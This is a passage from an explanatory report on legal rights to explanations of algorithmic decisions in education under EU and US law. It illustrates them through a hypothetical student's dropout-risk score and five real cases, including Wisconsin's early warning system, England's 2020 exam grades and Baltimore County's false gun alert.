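In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, it told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

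An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. A second court then asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the customer's data, the formula, the value the formula gave each of her details, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the company had used that formula.

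The Court of Justice instead held that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result, the kind of counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had recommended in 2017.

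Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. This procedure deals well with secrecy, but it does not make a complex method easier to understand.

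### An explanation for Leah

Suppose an EU district moved Leah automatically, using the unreadable network that scored her 0.70. Its letter might say:

> We used your school records from last year to estimate your risk of not graduating on time. Your score was 0.70, and we move students who score above 0.50 out of the advanced class. Your record shows 20 absences and a grade average of 1.9. With 8 absences and the same grades, you would have scored 0.40. With a grade average of 2.7 and the same absences, you would have scored 0.35. Either change would have kept you in the class.

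Her parents could understand this, and it would lead them to the 12 mistaken absences. The Court also noted that people have a separate right under Article 15 to see their personal data and check its accuracy, so the parents could request the attendance record whatever the letter said.

The district could produce some explanation with almost any model, but how much of "the procedure actually applied" it could describe would depend on the model.

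| Model | What the district could tell Leah | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short formula | Each absence added 0.02, so 12 fewer would have given 0.46 | The district must still put the formula into plain words |
| Black box with counterfactuals | With 8 absences, she would have scored 0.40 | This is true of her score but says little about the procedure |
| Black box with SHAP | Absences added 0.225 and grades 0.275 | The figures depend on the comparison group |
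| InterpretCC with group routing | Attendance supplied 0.60 of the 0.70 | Nobody can read how the attendance network works, and other data may have influenced the weights |
| Network that scores engagement from video | Her face lowered the score more than her voice did | No one can easily name a change in the video that would have altered the result |

A district could not meet the Court's standard with evidence of reliability alone, because telling Leah that 34% of flags are right would not explain how the system used her data. For solely automated decisions, EU law therefore requires an explanation even when test results are good, although the explanation can be far simpler than the model.

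### Which school uses the AI Act covers

The AI Act regulates systems by their purpose. It lists four uses in education as high-risk: deciding admission or assignment to schools and courses, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a person should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026, give examples but would not bind courts.

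| Use | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Recommending whether a student belongs in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk |
| Showing teachers students' engagement and progress | Generally not high-risk |
| Proposing marks that count towards a final grade | High-risk |
| Giving feedback on practice exercises | Not high-risk |
| Watching for cheating during an exam | High-risk |
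| Checking homework for plagiarism | Not high-risk |
| Watching corridors for bullying | Not high-risk as an education use, but possibly as a biometric one |

Whether Leah's early warning system is high-risk depends on how it is used. A vendor might sell it as a dashboard for teachers, which would generally not be high-risk, but the district might then use its scores to move students between classes, which would be. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the vendor's legal duties, so a district could end up with far more responsibility than it expected when it bought the software.

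Adding a counsellor would not take the system out of the high-risk category. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for or check a human decision, but not if they profile people. Scoring students to predict their future is profiling. The Commission does not seem to apply this limit consistently. Its draft would exempt software that a human proctor uses to confirm a suspicion of cheating, even though the software analyses one student's typing and mouse movements, which looks very much like profiling.

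### Documentation, logs and human oversight

For a high-risk system, the vendor must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and give the school instructions that allow staff to interpret the output and use it properly. The school must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These overseers must understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override it. Experiments on human oversight cast doubt on whether people can do this reliably. Public bodies must also assess the likely effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using most high-risk systems.

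These duties would give an appeal panel much of the evidence it needs, even if nobody can interpret the model. But schools generally have to keep the logs for only six months. Leah is due to graduate in about four years, so a district that kept her log only as long as required would delete it long before it could check whether the prediction was right. The district could also delete the log before her parents discovered the mistake in the attendance record.

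The AI Act also has its own right to an explanation, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. A person can ask the school for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. For the right to apply, the decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system and have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would cover Leah even if her counsellor had thought carefully about the move.

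But it may give her less information about the model. The school could describe the role of the score (she was above the cut-off, and the counsellor then checked her grades) without saying how the network calculated it. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which would require the school to say more. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an article predicting that the right would have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. The law firm CMS reported in March 2025 that a court had already asked the Court of Justice to interpret Article 86.

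### The ban on inferring emotions

The Act prohibits AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and inferring students' interest and attention is one example of a banned use. In an EU classroom, it would therefore be illegal for software to infer Leah's boredom from her face, but probably not from her clicks.

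The ban on inferring emotions from students' faces applies to readable rules as well as black boxes. An engagement score that a teacher could calculate by hand would still be illegal if it inferred emotions this way. Tracking where a student looks to detect cheating is different because the system does not have to infer an emotion. Systems that meet the medical or safety exception may still be regulated as high-risk, according to the Commission.

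### What applies now

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

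| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| GDPR rights on automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| Ban on inferring emotions in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 86 right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Documentation, logging and oversight of high-risk systems in education | 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Schools and vendors must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, although the amended duty does not require any particular level of knowledge.

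It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 applies yet. Before the amendment, Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not change the start date of the chapter that contains it. A student could argue that the right already exists because the list of high-risk uses is part of the Act, but a school could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules start in December 2027.

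The school has the better argument for software already in use. Under the amended text, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems introduced before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. The ban on certain practices applies regardless, and public authorities must comply by 2030 even if the design stays the same. A state school could therefore use an unchanged early warning system for several years before its students could rely on Article 86.

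Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators gave themselves more time without fixing this. For students, the delay means the GDPR remains the main source of a right to an explanation until at least the end of 2027.

### Due process and civil rights in the United States

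In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment requires public bodies to follow a fair procedure before they deprive someone of liberty or property. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a public school suspending a student for up to ten days must tell the student the charge, explain the evidence if the student denies it, and listen to the student's side. A school that suspended someone because proctoring software reported cheating would struggle to explain the evidence if it had only a score.

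Courts decide how much procedure is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. Letting Leah's parents see the inputs and rerunning the model would place little burden on the district and could expose the 12 false absences. But courts have often refused to treat a place in a particular class as a protected interest, so Leah might have no constitutional claim. These rules generally don't bind private schools. Teachers in Houston whose jobs were at stake used due process to challenge secret performance scores.

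Leah might do better under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). Her parents can inspect her education records, ask the school to correct errors, and demand a hearing if it refuses. This should be enough to remove the absences. The law would not entitle them to an explanation of the model, and they could not use it just to dispute the school's judgement about which class suits her.

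The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) lists several civil rights laws that school AI may implicate, including Title VI on race and national origin, Title IX on sex, and Section 504 on disability. Error rates for each group can reveal unequal effects, but the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI over such effects alone. They have to show intentional discrimination, which is harder when nobody can tell why a model produced its scores.

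The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) comes closer to regulating how schools use a score. A school evaluating a child for special education may not use any single measure, even an accurate and fully interpretable score, as the only criterion for deciding whether the child has a disability or what programme is appropriate.

### State laws and purchasing contracts

States can require more. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about educational enrolment or opportunity. In its original form, it required organisations to give people the main reasons for an adverse decision, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate the contents. The original text is therefore stronger evidence of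 what a state can require than of what Colorado schools must do for students today.

A district can also get information through its purchasing contracts, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that many districts lack the capacity to check vendors' claims or negotiate protective terms. It proposes that states set standards for buying AI, require impact assessments for high-risk systems, and give districts technical help. It also recommends ongoing monitoring after purchase, training for school leaders, and a ban or strict limits on predictive policing tools in schools.

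These are proposals, not existing duties, but a district could adopt some of them without a new law. Its contract could require the vendor to supply logs, rerun the model on corrected records, and let an appeal panel test the model. A large state would have more bargaining power than Leah's district, which might have to either accept a vendor's terms or not buy the product.

### Whether the law requires an interpretable model

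The strongest legal argument for interpretable models comes from the words "actually applied" in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. If nobody can follow the network's calculation, a district seems unable to describe the procedure it actually applied. An untested account written by a language model, or a SHAP chart based on a convenient comparison group, might describe a different procedure. The Court also refused to accept complexity as an excuse, so one could conclude that a district must not make these decisions with a model it cannot explain.

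Lawyers have read the judgment differently. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, summarised it as requiring detailed information on the data and formulas. CMS, another firm, gave the subtitle "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it" to *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025). The judgment supports CMS on this point. The Court said that the GDPR does not necessarily require disclosure of the full algorithm and that a complex formula alone would not be an adequate explanation, but it did not say that a company may always keep its formula secret.

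The Court's suggestion about varying a person's data also weakens the case for requiring interpretable models, because a district can do this with a black-box model. The explanation still has to be true, so the district should be able to show that it ran the same version of the model on the changed record and got the score it reported. A short formula would make this easier for a family to check, but publishing one without explaining it might not satisfy the Court.

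The AI Act leaves similar room for black boxes. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the school to interpret their output. This could be read as requiring interpretable models, but under the same article vendors must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and Article 14 refers to tools for interpreting the output. This wording suggests legislators expected some schools to use systems that need separate explanations, and perhaps some that cannot explain individual outputs at all.

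## What deployed systems in schools show

Five systems show what can happen when an education authority has to answer for a score or an alert. They are Wisconsin's dropout scores, England's exam grades in 2020, Houston's teacher ratings, the Dutch checks on student grants and a weapon detector in Baltimore County. They range from a profile with three inputs to a network that analyses video. For each system, the relevant questions are how complex it was, what the institution disclosed, who could contest an output, what went wrong, who answered for it and what remedy followed.

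### How well Wisconsin's system ranked students

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) is the closest real counterpart to the system that scored Leah, but its score is the predicted chance of graduating on time, so a low score means a high risk. The state education department trained new models every year for each grade, combining methods such as random forests and boosted trees. For eighth-graders in 2020–21, for example, it trained the model on data from the eighth-graders of 2011–12 to 2015–16, whose outcomes it already had. The inputs included test scores, attendance, discipline, family income, gender and race, as well as facts about the school and district.

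The department set the cut-off at 0.785. The margin of error was about 0.03 for nearly everyone, so in practice a student was labeled high-risk if they scored below about 0.755. Each year about 11% of students were labeled high-risk and 6% moderate-risk.

Perdomo and colleagues compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later outcomes. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. The AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 that earlier work on the system had estimated. The system still ranked students usefully, and did better than the Fragile Families Challenge might have led people to expect.

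The scores were much less reliable as probabilities, because they consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time. Among White students with a score of about 0.35, roughly 80% graduated on time, whereas a teacher who took the department's description of a score literally would have expected 35%. Perdomo and colleagues consider this error harmless in itself, since schools mainly use the scores to decide which students to look at first, and the order was broadly right.

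However, the error differed between groups. Non-White students with an 80% chance of graduating scored about 0.6, while White students with the same chance scored lower. If a school helped the lowest-scoring students first, non-White students' more accurate scores could have put them behind White students at the same real risk.

### Whether the high-risk label helped

To estimate the label's effect on graduation, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. A student whose score plus margin comes to 0.784 is labeled high-risk, and one at 0.786 is labeled moderate-risk. Students this close to the cut-off are otherwise much alike, so if those labeled high-risk graduate noticeably more often, the label is the likely reason. The researchers took students within 0.01 of the cut-off, fitted a straight line to the graduation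 rates on each side, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. They did the same for the boundary between low and moderate risk.

| Change of label | Students compared | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

A gain of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight harm, because so few of the 215,000 students were close enough to the cut-off to be useful.

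The estimate also covers only students near the line, who may respond differently from those at much greater risk, and it compares one warning label with a milder one. If counsellors helped everyone with either label, the gap between the two groups would be small even if the help worked well. The analysis excluded districts that never logged in to see the scores, but one login a year was enough for inclusion, and the data do not record what schools did for each student.

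Two earlier randomised trials of other early warning systems were no more encouraging. In the first, a one-year trial in 73 schools, those with a system had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement on the other outcomes. The second, a two-year trial in 41 schools, had similar results.

### Scoring schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on data about students' surroundings, such as school size, average test scores and the district's income, and tested both on about 40,000 students. Of the 11% of students the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% ranked as most at risk by the model without individual data.

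Students' surroundings predict dropout so well because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in a place like New York City.

Perdomo and colleagues conclude that help directed by either model would produce the same number of extra graduates. This depends on how the help works. Each model's list contains 4,400 students, or 11% of the test group. Without help, about 1,716 students on the full model's list would not graduate, compared with 1,408 on the other list. If tutoring raises every student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, either list yields 220 extra graduates. If tutoring instead works for one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate, the full model's list yields about 215 extra graduates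 and the other list 176. Perdomo and colleagues see no reason to expect the help to work better on the full model's list. They point out that students on the other list had better attendance and test scores and so may be easier to help, though nobody has tested this directly.

The model without individual data also misses struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of the test group had less than a 90% predicted chance of graduating under the full model but were not on the high-risk list of the model without individual data. But a state can act on a school's score by paying for smaller classes or better facilities, which it can't do with a list of names. Wisconsin's education department had asked for $20 million in 2011 to send to struggling districts. The governor cut the money, and the department turned to DEWS, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into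 Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*.

Both models were boosted trees, so none of this is evidence for using a simple model. The second was easier to justify because of its inputs. A district using it would not have to explain to Leah's parents why her suspensions counted against her. The finding therefore somewhat supports the wider argument against basing decisions on individual predictions.

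### False alarms by race and the state's reply

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. Much of this error rate follows from the cut-off for the high-risk label, which was applied even to students with a 75% predicted chance of graduating. Even perfectly accurate probabilities would therefore have put the label on many future graduates. Middle schools in Racine once used the scores to choose students for a programme that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom.

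The investigation also found that the system was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White students, and that the state had known since 2021 that its predictions were unfair. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were more accurate for non-White students, but both findings can be true. In the earlier example, students who changed schools were wrongly flagged more often, even though each flag was more likely to be right.

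Several people who used or received the scores knew little about them. The state's guide for schools did not mention that the inputs included race, gender and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. Students were surprised to learn that the system existed, so they could hardly have contested their labels.

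When the reporters asked whether the system was racist, a department spokesperson called it "math that reflects our systems" and later said the reporters had misunderstood how it worked, without explaining how. The department has since told García Mathewson that it was studying its early warning systems and considering changes (*Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*).

Civil rights lawyers interviewed for that article also questioned whether the system's use of race was legal. A public body that treats people differently by race needs a compelling reason and a narrowly designed method. Preventing dropout is a good reason, but the state would struggle to defend using race in a system that may not have prevented any. One of the lawyers suggested using aggregate data where that would serve the purpose, which is close to what Perdomo and colleagues propose.

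However, The Markup overstated the academic research when it reported that DEWS had "no effect" on graduation for high-risk students. The best estimate was a gain of about five points, which could have been due to chance. Both supporters and critics of the system could quote that result selectively.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. The education secretary had told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years, but the teachers' estimates were higher than the grades in those years. For larger classes, Ofqual therefore used the teachers' rankings and not their estimated grades.

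Its procedure first worked out how many of each grade a school should receive:

share at a grade = past share + r × (share predicted for this class − share predicted for past classes)

The past share came from the school's results in recent years. The predictions came from students' results in earlier national exams, and r was the fraction of the class for whom Ofqual had those results.

Suppose 10% of a school's past chemistry students got an A, and that earlier exams predict As for 15% of this year's class and 10% of past ones. With r equal to 1, the share is 10% + 5% = 15%, or three students in a class of 20. The three at the top of the ranking get an A. The student in fourth place gets a B, even if her teacher is sure she would have earned an A. (The full procedure also set marks and national grade boundaries, which could move students near a boundary.)

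Anyone comfortable with percentages can follow this calculation, but Ofqual didn't publish it until 13 August, in a 319-page technical report released the day students received their A-level results, which decide university places. The Royal Statistical Society had earlier offered Ofqual two experts, but would not accept a confidentiality agreement that it thought would stop them from commenting publicly.

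About 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades. Critics quickly found that the published rules favored private schools. Ofqual kept the teachers' grades for very small classes, because past results are a poor guide to how five students will do, and gave them some weight in slightly larger ones. Private schools have more small classes, so they gained more from teachers' generous grading. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from the previous year, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

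Students could not appeal their place in the ranking. Their school could appeal, but only on narrow grounds, such as the use of wrong data. If the weak results of earlier students at her school limited a strong student's grade, the procedure had worked as designed, so there was no error to report and no grounds for appeal.

After days of protest, Ofqual and the government announced on 17 August that students would get the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned, and the prime minister removed the education department's most senior civil servant. The education secretary, who had set the goal of keeping grades steady, stayed in office for another year. The remedy came quickly and covered every student, but the share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and some universities had more qualified applicants than places.

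### Houston's secret teacher scores

The Houston school district rated teachers with a "value-added" score, which estimates how much a teacher contributed to students' test results. In simplified terms, if a teacher's students averaged 57 on a test and their earlier results predicted 60, the teacher's score is −3. Houston bought its scores from the software company SAS, whose EVAAS system made the prediction from many students' results over several years. Its statistical method belongs to the same family as ordinary linear regression, but the calculation had many layers, and SAS kept the code and details as trade secrets.

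Teachers whose jobs were at risk sued with their union. In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that their due process claim could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district did not check the scores either. An expert for the teachers had limited access to the system and could not reproduce the scores. A mistyped test result or a fault in the code could have made a score wrong. Correcting one teacher's score would have meant rerunning the analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

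Teachers were harmed because they could lose their jobs over scores that nobody outside the company could verify. The judge did not find that any particular score was wrong. The judge also rejected the teachers' argument that using such scores was irrational, so the district could have kept a crude measure if it had let people check it.

The ruling also did not require SAS to disclose its trade secrets. The judge reasoned that if secret scores were incompatible with due process, the district should stop basing these decisions on them, and the company could keep its code private. The district had to answer for the system, although SAS had built it. In a settlement later that year, Houston agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher as long as the teacher could not verify them, and paid the union's legal costs.

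### The Dutch checks on student grants

Dutch students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant than those who lived at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the government agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to help choose whose address to check. The profile had three main inputs, and gave higher scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those whose address was near their parents'. Inspectors visited some of the addresses and might question neighbours. A student who seemed not to live there had to repay the extra grant and could also be fined.

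The profile was about as simple as a risk model can be, and it included neither ethnicity nor nationality. But students with a non-European migration background were more likely to be in vocational education and to live close to their parents, so the profile selected them disproportionately.

A profile like this can also look accurate simply because it determines who gets checked. Suppose two groups have 10,000 students each, and 4% of each group claim the grant wrongly. If inspectors check 600 students from the first group and 200 from the second, and find every wrongful claim among them, they will catch 24 people in the first group and 8 in the second. Three-quarters of the proven cases then come from the first group, even though wrongful claims are equally common in both. An agency that judged its profile only by the people it caught would think the profile had worked. Checking a random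 sample of students would expose the mistake.

Students could object to a decision and go to court, but the question in each case was whether that student lived at the address. The pattern became visible only in 2023, when journalists asked lawyers about many of these cases and found that nearly all the students had a migration background. DUO stopped using the profile. In 2024, the accounting firm PwC found indirect discrimination, meaning that a neutral-looking rule had disadvantaged one group without adequate justification. The education minister apologised that year. The Dutch data protection authority also concluded that the checks had been discriminatory and unlawful. The government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

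Anyone who read the three inputs could have suspected the effect, but proving it required data on students' backgrounds, which the national statistics office supplied. The profile ran for 11 years because nobody with the power to stop it compared its effects across those backgrounds, and a simpler formula would not have changed that.

### The weapon alert in Baltimore County

In 2023, Baltimore County's public schools introduced Omnilert, software that searches camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Police drew their guns on him.

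Several people review an alert before it should reach the police. Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at it first, as Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel it, and only a validated alert should lead to a call to the police. Principals and others also receive the alerts, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), which gives this timeline:

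| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Human review caught the software's mistake within two minutes, but the mistake got back into the system because the principal had not seen the cancellation. Maryland's inspector general for education, an independent state watchdog, found that zooming in on the image on a phone could hide the cancellation message, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Fifteen people had received the alert. The district said it had trained its administrators in person, but the inspector general could not confirm this because the district had no attendance records.

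Making the network interpretable would probably not have helped. The reviewers did not need to know how it worked, because they could see that the picture showed no gun. Interpretability matters more for finding out why the alert happened, and the accounts differ on this. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Matthews reports that hand movements and the object's position and reflections combined to cause it. Engineers could test these explanations by editing the image and running the software again, but none of the published accounts describes such a test.

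Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias, partly because the software looks for objects and does not take race or gender into account. This is weak reassurance, because the Dutch profile did not use ethnicity either, and image software can make more mistakes about some groups even without data on race. To check for bias, the district would have to compare false alert rates between groups of students. The finding also concerns the software, whereas the grandfather had asked whether the principal would have called the police about White students.

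### What the Baltimore lawsuit alleges

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that police ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them unlawfully, that the schools lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent, according to the *Omnilert* page of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. They want damages and a court order stopping the district from using such software until it has proper rules for verifying alerts and passing on cancellations.

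The complaint alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90% and that officers told the students afterwards that "AI is not the best", according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026). If so, the police acted on an alert from software they distrusted. Omnilert has said that its system worked as designed by passing a possible threat to people for review, but it declined to comment on the lawsuit. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

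The students allege that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false, citing the inspector general. Matthews points out that the inspector general's figures were narrower. Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they passed on required a call to the police. For every 10,000 objects flagged, that would be 400 alerts to the schools and fewer than four calls. Some of the other alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so they were not all mistakes. Even so, staff who receive over a hundred alerts for each one that requires a call to the police need a very dependable way to learn that an alert is over.

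The inspector general recommended training staff and police twice a year and reviewing how many people get alerts. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained all its administrators, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. It is still unclear whether the vendor is also liable. In Eberhart's (2026) *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, law professor Michele Gilman says that the students' lawyers will have to prove a direct link between the product and the harm, but that later mistakes by school staff and police "don't necessarily erase" the company's own negligence.

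### Complexity, disclosure and appeal

| | Wisconsin | England | Houston | Netherlands | Baltimore County |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Combined tree models, over 40 inputs | Published formula and teacher rankings | Layered statistical model | Three main inputs | Image network |
| Disclosure | Partial; many students and staff unaware | Full, but on results day | Code and details secret | Students not told the profile | Alert images shared with staff; workings not public |
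| Who could contest an output | No clear route for students | Schools, on narrow grounds | Teachers, but without the means to check scores | Students, one case at a time | Reviewers could cancel; students had no chance |
| What went wrong | False alarms, unequal ranking, uncertain benefit | Past school results limited students' grades | Nobody could verify scores | Indirect discrimination | Cancelled alert still led to armed police |
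| Who answered | State department, in brief statements | Regulator and a senior official | District | Agency and minister | District so far; lawsuit pending |
| Remedy | Review of the system | Higher of two grades for everyone | No dismissals based on unverifiable scores | Compensation | Retraining; damages sought |

The two systems that were easiest to follow, in England and the Netherlands, did some of the most widespread damage. Supporters of simple models can fairly answer that they never promised a readable rule would be a good one, and that critics in England found the advantage for small classes within days because they could read the rule. But the Dutch profile was simpler and stayed in use for 11 years. Publicity probably explains the difference better than complexity does, since hundreds of thousands of students in England received their grades on the same morning, while Dutch students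 faced inspectors one at a time.

England's report let outsiders trace an unfair pattern to a specific rule. Wisconsin gave researchers its data and models, so they could measure unequal treatment even though nobody could follow the combined trees by hand. Access to many predictions and outcomes was more useful than a readable formula for proving that a system treats groups differently.

Institutions do not always give that access willingly. In Lawrence, Kansas, student journalists requested records about software that scans students' accounts for safety risks, after the district switched vendors without announcing it. The district took months to respond, and a federal judge ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). Few families could bring a case like that to learn which software their school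 uses.

Secrecy harmed teachers in Houston, and a simpler model would not have prevented that harm, because they could not have checked a secret formula even if it was short. Publishing the code would have helped their expert, though a teacher might still have needed the expert to check a score. Missing or narrow appeals were a separate problem. Students in England could read exactly how the procedure worked but had no way to argue that it was unfair to them.

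Of the five cases, only Baltimore County's involved output from a network that nobody could follow, and the decisive failure there was a missed message. That does not show complexity is harmless, because reviewers in that case could check the picture at a glance. An engagement score drawn from an hour of video cannot be checked that way, and none of the five cases involves such a score.

### How far five cases can go

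These cases became well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often school systems fail or whether simple ones fail more often than complex ones. They may even make that comparison misleading, because outsiders can prove a failure more easily when they can read the rule. Suppose 20 of 100 simple systems and 20 of 100 complex ones fail seriously, and outsiders detect half of the failures in the simple systems but only a tenth of those in the complex ones. The public would hear of ten simple failures and two complex ones, although both kinds failed equally often.

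The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. England had a national regulator and a government under intense pressure, Houston's teachers had a union and a legal interest in their jobs, and the Dutch students had a data protection authority with access to national statistics. No institution ran the same system with and without an explanation, or with and without an appeal. To learn which of these safeguards protects students, researchers would have to follow a group of systems chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, including those that receive no news coverage.
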